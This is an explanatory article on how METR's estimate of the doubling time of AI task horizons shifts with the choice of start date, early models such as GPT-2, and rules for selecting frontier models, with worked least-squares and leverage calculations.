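# How the Doubling Time of AI Task Horizons Depends on the Models and Dates Included

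## How the doubling time is measured

METR is a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests how much work AI models can carry out on their own. In March 2025 it began to report the results as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes about half the time. The language models of 2019 could handle only tasks that take a person a few seconds. By February 2026 METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about twelve hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate.

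Growth of that kind is easiest to describe by its *doubling time*, the time it takes the leading models' horizon to double. METR's first published estimate was about seven months. Estimates based on more recent models alone are about four months or less.

METR calculates the doubling time in two steps. It first estimates a horizon for each model from its successes and failures on a fixed set of tasks. It then plots those horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line. The difference between the seven-month and four-month estimates comes mainly from the second step.

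### From test results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure using 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A longer task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files. METR puts the human time for this task at 56 minutes. One of the long tasks, at eight hours, is to write custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. A program scores every answer.

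METR obtained most of the human times by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, giving them the same instructions that the AI models get, and recording how long their successful attempts took. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which suits quantities that vary by multiples. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. For tasks with no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate. These tasks make up 29% of the enlarged task set that METR introduced in 2026, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

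Each AI model then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original work by the count in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The model works inside a *scaffold*, a program that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. Plotted against human time, the results slope downwards, since models succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve to them, called a logistic curve:

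log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each model has its own α, which reflects its general ability, and β, which sets how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, which happens where log₂(human time) equals α/β. The human time at that point is the model's 50% time horizon.

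For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models when the paper came out, the curve crossed 50% success at around 50 minutes. The data-conversion task is slightly longer, at 56 minutes, so the model's predicted success rate on tasks of that length is slightly below 50%.

The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With that value, the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour has about an 80% chance of completing a twelve-minute task, a 65% chance on a half-hour task and a 35% chance on a two-hour task.

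Many of the tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. To stop large families from dominating the fit, METR gives their tasks less weight, so a family of nine tasks counts about three times as much as a task that stands alone.

METR corrects common misreadings of this number on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon is also not the longest task a model can do, although Epoch AI loosely describes it that way before setting out the method correctly. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded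 every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A horizon also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. The people used for comparison are skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Horizons based on the maintainers' times would be far shorter. It's therefore unwise to rely heavily on any single horizon, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the 2026 task set. The doubling time is more reliable because it is calculated from the slope of the trend line.

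### From time horizons to a doubling time

Nothing in the calculation so far involves a calendar. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons; they come in only when someone plots the results. METR puts each model's release date on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of its horizon on the vertical axis, then fits a straight line by least squares:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × (release date, in years)

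On this scale, each increase of one unit is a doubling, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. The slope b is therefore the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1/b years. With natural logarithms, the slope is b ln 2, or about 0.693b, and dividing ln 2 by it gives the same doubling time.

The slope in the 2025 paper is 1.76 doublings a year, or 1.22 per year in natural logarithms. Dividing 365 days by 1.76 gives a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 (2 to the power 1.76) a year. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that horizons doubled "a little less than twice a year" from 2019 through 2025.

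Two models are enough to illustrate how a trend line gives a doubling time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Nguyen and Fithian give its horizon as 4 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about 23 months later with a horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 12.5-fold, or 3.6 doublings, which is one doubling every 6.4 months. This is only a rough check because the two horizons come from different versions of the task set. Replacing either model with another would change the result. A line fitted to a dozen models is steadier, but it also depends on which models are included.

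Error in the human times has little effect on the slope. If METR's contractors take twice as long as the workers a reader has in mind, correcting for that halves every horizon. This moves every point on the plot down by exactly one doubling without changing the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, and the reanalysis allowed for the uncertainty in it. A systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

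That protection holds only when an error affects old and new models alike. In early 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from becoming too extreme. According to a research note from METR (2026), the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and those of earlier models by less. Lowering recent horizons more than earlier ones flattens the trend line, so this kind of correction slightly lengthens the doubling time. ErnestScribbler raises another possible error that would affect models unevenly, which is that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks. The public data are not enough to tell whether it did.

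### The 2025 result and the three versions

Kwa and colleagues fitted their line to 11 *frontier models* (models among the most capable of their time) released between 2019 and 2025. They reported a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days, which corresponds to growth of about 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold per year. In the first version of the paper, they counted 13 frontier models and expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. In the revised version, they expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

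The interval comes from a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeating a calculation on randomly resampled data. Each round drew task families at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then drew tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way. It then used the resampled data to fit a new success curve for each model, calculate a new horizon from each curve, and fit a new line to the horizons. The interval covers the middle 95% of the doubling times from 10,000 rounds.

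So the interval of 166 to 240 days shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had written other tasks or if the models' runs had turned out differently. It does not include uncertainty from the choice of models, because all 10,000 rounds used the same 11.

METR has published three versions of the estimate. TH1, of March 2025, used the original paper's 170 tasks: 66 steps of a few seconds each, known as SWAA; 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection whose tasks take from about a minute to about 30 hours; and 7 eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench. TH1.1, of January 2026, kept the method and enlarged the set to 228 tasks in 79 families. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented TH2, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. These were needed because models had nearly saturated TH1.1 by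 February, only weeks after its release, according to a METR progress report (2026). Once a model solves most of the longest tasks in a set, the set provides little evidence of the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to 50%.

Reports of the doubling time do not always make clear which models it covers. In its account of the November update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) attributed a doubling time of four months to METR's original plot, whose headline figure was seven months. The shorter figure has some basis, because Kwa and colleagues also fitted a line to just the seven frontier models released in 2024 and 2025, which gave 143 days, or a little under five months. Fits that include newer models have since given about four months or less.

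A doubling time of 143 days is well outside the published interval of 166 to 240 days, although both results came from the same paper and used the same tasks and formula. The results do not contradict each other, because the interval does not account for changes to the list of models. The interval therefore cannot determine which figure to use. The same data give a doubling time of about seven months or one closer to four, depending on which points are used to fit the line, so choosing a figure requires deciding which points to include.

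## The start date and the models from before 2023

The simplest way to choose which models to include is to set a start date for the fit. METR's published line starts with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. Starting the same calculation in 2024 cuts the doubling time by almost half without changing any model's horizon. This is partly because horizons rose faster towards the end of the period. But a straight-line fit also gives the most weight to the models furthest from the average date, and only a few early models are that far out. Even so, the seven-month doubling time depends on them less than one might expect.

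### How one model can tilt the line

Least squares chooses the line that makes the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. With x for a model's release date and y for the logarithm of its horizon, the slope of that line is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the dates and of the logarithms, and Σ means adding up over all the models.

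Rearranging the formula makes it easier to see what each model contributes. Imagine a separate line from each model to the centre of the plot, the point (x̄, ȳ), and work out how steep each one is. The fitted slope is a weighted average of all those slopes. Each model's weight is

w = (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²

which is its share of the squared spread in release dates. Because the distance is squared, a model twice as far from the average date counts four times as much.

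The usual measure of a single point's pull is its *leverage*. For a straight line fitted to n points, it is

h = 1/n + w

A model's leverage is how far the fitted line moves at that model's date when the model's value moves by one unit. If a model has a leverage of 0.5, doubling its horizon raises the line at that date by half a doubling. The leverages of all the points in a straight-line fit add up to 2, so the average in a fit to twelve models is about 0.17.

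An online course page, *AI Doubling Rate*, lists METR's TH1 horizons with exact release dates. Up to April 2025, the list contains twelve *record-setting models*, meaning models with a longer measured horizon than any earlier release. OpenAI made the GPT models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, and Anthropic made the Claude models. The page rounds o3's horizon to 1.6 hours, but the table uses METR's more exact figure of 94 minutes.

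| Model | Release | TH1 horizon | Years from average date | Share of squared spread | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Feb 2019 | 2.4 seconds | −4.42 | 45.0% | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | −3.13 | 22.6% | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 36.3 seconds | −1.34 | 4.1% | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 minutes | −0.34 | 0.3% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 (November version) | Nov 2023 | 8.5 minutes | +0.31 | 0.2% | 0.09 |
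| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 minutes | +0.82 | 1.6% | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18.7 minutes | +0.93 | 2.0% | 0.10 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22.0 minutes | +1.16 | 3.1% | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Oct 2024 | 29.6 minutes | +1.27 | 3.7% | 0.12 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 41.1 minutes | +1.39 | 4.4% | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56.1 minutes | +1.61 | 6.0% | 0.14 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 94 minutes | +1.75 | 7.1% | 0.15 |

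The models' average release date is in mid-July 2023. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are a quarter of the models but account for 72% of the squared spread in release dates around that average. GPT-2 alone accounts for 45%, more than the nine models from 2023 onwards combined. Only GPT-2 and GPT-3 have above-average leverage.

The centre of the plot is at 6.3 minutes, the geometric mean of the horizons. The horizon doubled 7.3 times in the 4.42 years from GPT-2 to the centre, or once every 221 days. It doubled 3.9 times in the 1.75 years from the centre to o3, or once every 164 days. The fit gives the slope from GPT-2 more than six times the weight of the slope to o3, so the fitted doubling time is much closer to 221 days.

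Adding 2.4 seconds to GPT-2's horizon would also change the doubling time more than twice as much as adding an hour and a half to o3's. If METR had measured GPT-2 at 4.8 seconds instead of 2.4, the doubling time for the whole list would be 220 days instead of 208. If it had measured o3 at a little over three hours instead of 94 minutes, the doubling time would be 203 days.

### The fit from different starting dates

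For all twelve models, with dates in years and horizons in doublings, the products in the numerator of the slope formula add up to 76.4 and the squared distances in the denominator add up to 43.4. The slope is therefore 1.76 doublings a year, or one every 208 days. This is within a day of the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues published for 11 frontier models, so the list is a fair stand-in for theirs.

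Removing the models one at a time from the early end, and refitting each time, gives the following results.

| Fit begins with | Models | Doubling time | First model's share of squared spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Feb 2019 | 12 | 208 days | 45% |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 11 | 196 days | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, Mar 2022 | 10 | 174 days | 52% |
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 9 | 189 days | 51% |
| GPT-4 (November version), Nov 2023 | 8 | 147 days | 48% |
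| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7 | 114 days | 30% |

GPT-2 has a leverage of 0.53, but removing it shortens the doubling time by only 12 days. Leverage measures how much a point could move the fitted line. How much it actually does also depends on the point's distance from the line fitted to the other models, and GPT-2 is not far from that line. Its horizon is 2.4 seconds, while the line fitted to all twelve models gives about 1.7 seconds.

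Removing all three models from before 2023, including GPT-2, shortens the estimated doubling time from 208 days to 189, which is still more than six months. Also removing the two versions of GPT-4 released in 2023 shortens it to 114 days. On these horizons, those two versions account for about four-fifths of the difference between the estimates that start in 2019 and 2024.

The same arithmetic explains why the two versions of GPT-4 matter so much. In the full list, they have almost no weight because their dates are close to the average. Without the older models, the average date moves to July 2024, and the first GPT-4 is far enough from it to account for 51% of the squared spread. In every fit in the table except the last, one model at the start carries roughly half the weight, and a later start date only shifts that weight to a newer model.

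Nor does the doubling time fall steadily as the start date moves forward. It is shorter from 2022 than from 2023. Comparing pairs of models is crude, but it shows why:

- From GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, the horizon doubled about every 287 days.
- From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, it grew ninefold in a year, one doubling every 115 days.
- From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, 14 months later, it did not even double once.
- From GPT-4o to o3, it doubled about every 101 days.

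A fit that starts in March 2022 includes the jump to GPT-4, while one that starts in March 2023 begins just after the jump and includes the slow growth that followed. The first record-setting model of 2024 came at the end of that slow period, so a fit that starts in 2024 begins at a low point and covers the fast growth that came after. There are decent reasons to start in 2024, but doing so also favours a short doubling time, and people chose that date after seeing the data.

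Even later start dates can give even shorter doubling times. In a note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which is one doubling about every three and a half months.

None of the fits in the table is an official METR estimate. The fits over the shortest periods include so few models and cover so little time that the choice of recent models also matters a great deal. For 2024 and 2025, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days from their own list of seven frontier models, while the seven record-setting models used here give 114 days.

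### Why METR reached back to 2019

METR's first fits included no models from before 2023, and they gave shorter doubling times than the seven months it found later. In exploratory work for the paper, Kwa and colleagues measured nine models released in 2023 and 2024, all at or near the frontier, using only the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, and about every three months when they kept only the models from 2024.

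They did not trust either number as a basis for forecasting. The data set covered only two years and about five doublings, and the error bars were very wide. Only two of the nine models dated from 2023, and dropping them halved the doubling time, so the estimate is a poor basis for a five-year forecast.

An error in the slope of the trend shifts a forecast more than a proportionally equal error in the horizons. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1. If its horizon is 39 minutes and the doubling time is 218 days, AI reaches a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date slips by 0.6 years if every horizon is actually half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time is actually twice as long.

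To get a steadier slope, METR needed to cover a longer period by measuring older models. HCAST could not measure them because its shortest tasks take a person about a minute, and the models of 2019 and 2020 fail at every task that long. So METR wrote SWAA ("software atomic actions"), which lowered the shortest human time in the full task set from one minute to under two seconds.

SWAA consists of single steps that a software developer might take during other work. Three of its five task families are multiple-choice questions about which file has some property, which team should look into an alert, and what to do with a request. One example is choosing which of four files, including "credentials.txt", is most likely to contain a password. The tasks in the other two families are to fill in a missing word of code or answer a simple sum.

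METR took some care not to tailor these questions to the result. The people who wrote them had not seen any model attempt them, and METR developed the prompt for the models on a separate set of questions. METR started with 71 questions and dropped those that more than one human tester failed, which left 66.

METR's normal set-up adds between a few seconds and a few tens of seconds to every attempt, which is too much to time people accurately on a two-second question. So for SWAA, METR's own staff answered the questions in a purpose-built web app that timed only reading the question and choosing an answer.

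SWAA allowed METR to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and to run a *retrodiction*, a test of whether a trend fitted to later data correctly predicts earlier data. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line to the models of 2023 to 2025 using only HCAST and RE-Bench, extended it backwards, and compared it with the line fitted to all models and all tasks. Leaving SWAA out of the fit to the later models was sensible, because it kept the tasks used to measure the early models from influencing the line meant to predict their results.

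The gap between the later trend and the full-range trend widened between versions of the paper. In the first version, the doubling time was 191 days for the later models and 212 days for the full range, so growth in the later period was about 11% faster than the long-run rate. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the later trend retrodicted the longer one well. In the revised version, which added o3, the doubling times were 172 and 207 days, so growth in the later period was about 20% faster. Kwa and colleagues now wrote that the later trend "may be faster than the longer-term trend", though the difference was still within the margin of error.

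The record-setting models allow a similar check, although it is less independent because their horizons include SWAA results throughout. The line fitted from March 2023, extended backwards, predicts horizons of 0.9 seconds for GPT-2, 5 seconds for GPT-3 and 58 seconds for GPT-3.5. The measured values are 2.4, 8.9 and 36 seconds. This is a respectable result for a line fitted without those models, since every prediction is within a factor of three over a period in which horizons grew more than 2,000-fold.

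The line fitted from 2024 fails the same check badly. It puts GPT-2's horizon at 0.006 seconds and the first GPT-4's at 51 seconds, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes for that GPT-4. The line is therefore already wrong for a model much newer than those that only SWAA could measure. The faster rate could still describe 2024 and 2025, but it cannot have held since 2019, or even since early 2023.

### What the early horizons rest on

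The first argument against including the early models is that METR could observe them doing very little. GPT-3 scored zero on both HCAST and RE-Bench, and GPT-3.5 scored 1% on HCAST and zero on RE-Bench. METR didn't run GPT-2 on either, because it can't take in enough text at once to work inside METR's scaffold. Kwa and colleagues gave it a zero on all of those tasks because the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero. This assumption looks safe, and they report that removing the zeros has a negligible effect.

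The early horizons therefore depend on SWAA, where GPT-2 scored 40%, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. The first GPT-4 scored 98%, and most later models scored close to 100%, so SWAA barely distinguishes between them. The paper's table of scores has no SWAA entry for o3, so GPT-2 and o3, the two ends of the line, have no measured task in common. Putting them on the same line assumes that three seconds of human time on a multiple-choice question and three hours on a programming project belong on one scale.

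That scale has few tasks in the middle. Most SWAA tasks take between 2 and 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gap limits their ability to measure horizons within it, and GPT-3.5's horizon of 36 seconds falls in that gap. In METR's tests, the model got nearly all the shorter tasks right and nearly all the longer ones wrong, and 36 seconds is where a smooth curve through those results crosses 50%. This is one reason to be wary of the ninefold increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and of the short doubling time that results from starting a fit in 2022.

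Guessing is another problem at the bottom of the scale. Picking at random on a four-option question gives the right answer 25% of the time, and 40% is not far above that. METR's curve does not adjust for guessing. Kwa and colleagues say this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change the results.

Two of the three early models are also substitutes. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 or the early 2022 versions of GPT-3.5, so METR tested davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as equivalent in performance, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. OpenAI released davinci-002 in August 2023, more than three years after its date on the plot. If it is better than the original GPT-3, the early part of the line is too high and the estimated doubling time is too long. If both substitutes have twice the horizon of the originals,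 the correct doubling time for the twelve models would be 196 days, not 208.

The human times could have the opposite effect. HCAST's times include reading general instructions and other activity outside the question itself, while SWAA's do not. When METR staff reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts, they found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A minute of HCAST time therefore contains less work on the question than a minute of SWAA time. Measuring both the same way would lengthen the early horizons relative to the later ones, which would flatten the trend line and increase the doubling time.

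SWAA, the large batch of very easy tasks added to measure the old models, also has some influence on the horizons of newer ones. According to METR's research note on its modelling choices, the logistic curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. This tends to make the curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower that horizon by up to 35%, or about 0.6 of a doubling.

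Another objection is that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are base models, trained to continue a piece of text. Developers had not yet trained models to hold a conversation or use tools to complete a task. In one of METR's transcripts, the scaffold reminded davinci-002 of the exact format for issuing a command, and the model responded with a string of commands in the wrong format. Its score of zero on HCAST partly reflects this inability to issue commands correctly, a skill that later models gained through training. It would have scored zero even on tasks whose content it could handle.

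On this view, the trend before 2023 reflects how quickly larger text predictors got better at answering a single short question, while the trend since then reflects how quickly developers learned to build agents. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some of the growth since 2024 may come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions. If that is right, a doubling time averaged over both periods does not describe the growth in either one.

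### What the early models add

If the three early horizons are all too long or all too short by a factor of two, the doubling time still stays between about six and eight months. Halving them gives 186 days, and doubling them gives 235 days. Most of the problems with guessing, stand-ins and timing could plausibly cause errors of about that size, and some of those errors offset each other.

Measurement error in the old models cannot explain the gap between the full-range doubling time and the 114 days of the 2024 fit. Even a large error in GPT-2's horizon would not change the full-range figure much. If that horizon were half a second instead of 2.4, the doubling time would be 184 days, and at three seconds it would be 211. To bring the doubling time down to 114 days, all three early horizons would have to be about 127 times shorter. GPT-2's would then be roughly 0.02 seconds, less time than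 a person needs to read a single word.

Including the early models does make the fitted slope more certain. The slope's uncertainty is proportional to the scatter of the points around the line, divided by the square root of the sum of their squared distances from the mean date. That square root is about eight times larger for the twelve models released since 2019 than for the seven released since 2024, so with the same scatter, the slope fitted from 2024 is about eight times as uncertain.

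A single new result can shift the fit starting in 2024 much more than the fit starting in 2019. If METR had found o3's horizon to be twice as long, the doubling time would have fallen from 114 days to 94 in the 2024 fit, but only from 208 days to 203 in the 2019 fit. An error of that size is quite possible, since individual horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

This stability comes from assuming that the rate of progress was constant throughout. If it was, the early models are very informative, and leaving them out would waste useful data. If the rate changed, including them gives a stable estimate of an average of the old and new rates. GPT-2's result is evidence about the speed of progress in 2025 only under the disputed assumption that progress was as fast then as in 2019.

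The early models are good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially for years, through several changes in how developers build models, but weak evidence about the current pace. They also show why a forecast should not rest on the latest twelve months alone. Even a fit to the TH1 horizons that includes only models since 2023 does not produce a four-month doubling time.

This last point depends on the task set, because METR has since revised the later horizons but not the early ones. METR's results page describes TH1 as covering models from 2019 to November 2025. In TH1.1, METR re-estimated GPT-4 and later models, but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to about 4. A line from 2019 that uses TH1.1 horizons therefore needs TH1 values for its first three points.

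The three borrowed points almost completely hide the effect of the revision. For the nine record-setting models from GPT-4 to o3, replacing the TH1 horizons with TH1.1 horizons, rounded to the minute, shortens the doubling time from 189 days to about 153. When the borrowed points are included, the same replacement slightly lengthens the full-range doubling time, from 208 days to about 212. The full-range estimate can therefore hardly change between task sets and still be poor evidence that the recent rate has held steady.

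## Which models count as frontier

The doubling time is supposed to describe the best AI models, but companies release many models a year, and most are smaller, cheaper or weaker than the best one available. Anyone who calculates the doubling time therefore needs a rule for choosing which models released after the start date to include in the fit.

For models released from 2024 to mid-2025, the common rules for choosing frontier models give doubling times between about 114 and 130 days. Changing the start date produces a much wider spread. The choice of rule still matters because each rule has its own bias, and a bias that hardly affects a slope fitted to six years of data can shift one fitted to one or two years.

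### Four ways to prepare the same data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated one analysis on data prepared in four ways:

- **Record-setters:** keep only models that beat every earlier release, as Epoch AI and METR have both done by default.
- **Named releases:** keep the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whatever they scored, and leave out minor variants.
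- **Daily maximum:** for every day, take the best score available so far, so that each record carries forward until another model beats it.
- **Daily interpolation:** join consecutive records with straight lines and read off a value for every day.

METR's TH1 horizons show how these rules affect a trend's slope. The seven record-setting models from GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025 give a doubling time of 114 days. The next two records were xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, at 1 hour 50 minutes, and GPT-5 in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

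| Rule | Records to April 2025 | Records to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 114 days | 125 days |
| Named releases (approximate) | 115 days | 122 days |
| Daily maximum | 130 days | 126 days |
| Daily interpolation | 125 days | 128 days |

The second row leaves out o1-preview and the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they are minor variants, and Grok 4 because xAI is not one of Epoch AI's three companies. The test is incomplete because a full list would also add flagship models that set no record.

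The rules disagree more over the shorter period because growth was uneven. Horizons grew quickly in the first five weeks and the last seven, but doubled only about once every 157 days in between. In the fit to record-setters, GPT-4o and o3 together account for 62% of the squared spread in dates, so the fitted line depends mostly on the two ends of the period. The daily rules give more weight to the slow middle. Under the daily maximum, o3 counts for only one day because the series ends on its release date.

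Fitting a line to every model METR has measured could change the result much more. METR's list includes models that were never close to the record, and those would pull the line down wherever they fall. Adding one model with a half-hour horizon in August 2025 to the nine record-setters would lengthen the doubling time from 125 days to 162. The slope would be unaffected if weaker models trailed the best by a constant factor and METR had measured them evenly throughout. But according to its log, METR added several of them in 2025, including DeepSeek and Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so a fit to every model would partly reflect METR's decision to start testing weaker ones.

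### How frequent releases can look like faster progress

Epoch AI added the interpolated version because more frequent releases can "mechanically" look like faster progress. This happens when records are carried forward, because the best released model on any given day is somewhat behind what companies could release, and the gap grows until the next release.

Suppose the best possible horizon doubles every six months for four years, and companies release one model a year for the first two years and one a month for the next two. The best released model is out of date by an average of six months, or one doubling, in the first period and by about two weeks in the second. A daily series of the longest horizon released so far therefore starts well below the true line and ends almost on it, so a straight-line fit gives a doubling time of 5.3 months instead of six. Interpolating between the releases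 gives the correct six months.

This did not happen between May 2024 and August 2025, when the gaps between records varied from four to twelve weeks with no clear trend. It is a bigger risk in fits that start in 2019, because only three models set records in the first four years and nine did in the next two.

Plotting each model once, on its release date, avoids the lag but gives busy periods more weight. Daily data avoid that weighting but turn nine models into 452 data points without adding any evidence, so a standard margin of error calculated from them would be far too small. Epoch AI accounted for this when it tested how stable its results were, dropping one model at a time from the release-based data but whole blocks of 10% of the data from the daily series. Its broad conclusions were the same under all four rules, which is decent evidence that the choice of rule did not create the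 recent speed-up.

### Lucky measurements become records

Keeping only record-setters also biases the data toward models whose horizons were overestimated by chance. Every measured horizon includes some random error, so of two equally capable models, the one with the higher measurement is more likely to set a record and stay in the data.

Suppose METR correctly measures one model at 60 minutes. A year later, four companies release models in the same month, all with a true horizon of 240 minutes, and METR measures them in turn at 200, 380, 150 and 290 minutes. The geometric mean of the four measurements is 240, so a fit to all five models gives the correct doubling time of six months. Of these four, the record-setting rule keeps only the models measured at 200 and 380 minutes. Their geometric mean is 276 minutes, which lowers the estimated doubling time to about five and a half months.

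The slope would be correct if every record were too high by the same factor, but the bias can grow during a series. The first model always counts as a record, so luck doesn't affect whether it is selected. After that, the more models METR tests in a given period, the more likely it is that one of them gets a result that is too high by chance. Noisier measurements also inflate the records more, and the noise has increased as models have approached the limit of METR's tasks. The bias is partly offset because a lucky record is hard to beat. In the example, a model with a true horizon of 340 minutes would be a real advance six months later, but if METR measured it correctly, it would fall below the inflated record and be left out.

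The margins between real records are often small. Grok 4's horizon was less than a fifth longer than o3's. One commenter on the forum post *How to game the METR plot* put the average success rates at 66% for o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes. On those figures, each extra percentage point lengthens the horizon by about 13%, so Grok 4's lead over o3 amounts to less than 1.5 points. Another commenter pointed out that the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The lower bound is below GPT-5's estimate.

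These intervals make the problem look worse than it probably is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, explains that the errors are highly correlated between models. If METR's three-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, and no model gains an advantage over the others. Only luck specific to one model can make it appear to set a record when it hasn't. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much such luck shortens the measured doubling time, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from seven months to four.

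### Removing one model at a time

Refitting the line with each model left out in turn is a simple way to test whether the slope depends on one lucky result.

| Model left out | Seven models, to April 2025 | Nine models, to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 114 days | 125 days |
| GPT-4o | 128 days | 136 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 105 days | 119 days |
| o1-preview | 115 days | 126 days |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 114 days | 125 days |
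| o1 | 115 days | 125 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 110 days | 125 days |
| o3 | 120 days | 128 days |
| Grok 4 | – | 122 days |
| GPT-5 | – | 123 days |

No single model is responsible for the short doubling time, and most have little effect on it. The two with the most influence are at the start. GPT-4o is below the fitted line and makes it steeper, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out five weeks later with twice the horizon, makes it flatter. o3 is the most influential of the later models, but removing it adds only six days to the seven-model doubling time and three to the other.

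Changing a model's estimated time horizon can affect the doubling time almost as much as removing the model. The seven-model fit uses METR's later estimate of 94 minutes for o3, while Kwa and colleagues give around 110 minutes. Using their figure shortens the doubling time from 114 to 109 days.

Removing models from the list also cannot show how adding others would change the doubling time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, is not on the list because it did not beat the GPT-4 version from the previous November, but someone could still reasonably call it a frontier model. It would be the earliest point in the seven-model fit, and the doubling time would be 105 days if its horizon were five minutes and 117 days if it were eight. Kwa and colleagues sorted the models they measured into 12 "frontier" and 4 "near-frontier" ones, and which group a model falls into depends on small judgements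 like this. Their own fit to models from 2024 gave 143 days, which is longer than any figure in the table.

To test larger changes to the list, researchers can bootstrap over the models, leaving some out of each round and counting others two or three times. METR's headline interval did not include this, but Kwa and colleagues resampled the models 10,000 times in a separate sensitivity analysis. They compared how resampling models, tasks and runs affected the predicted date when AI would reach a one-month horizon. They had low confidence in the trend from 2024 and 2025 alone because it was based on only seven models.

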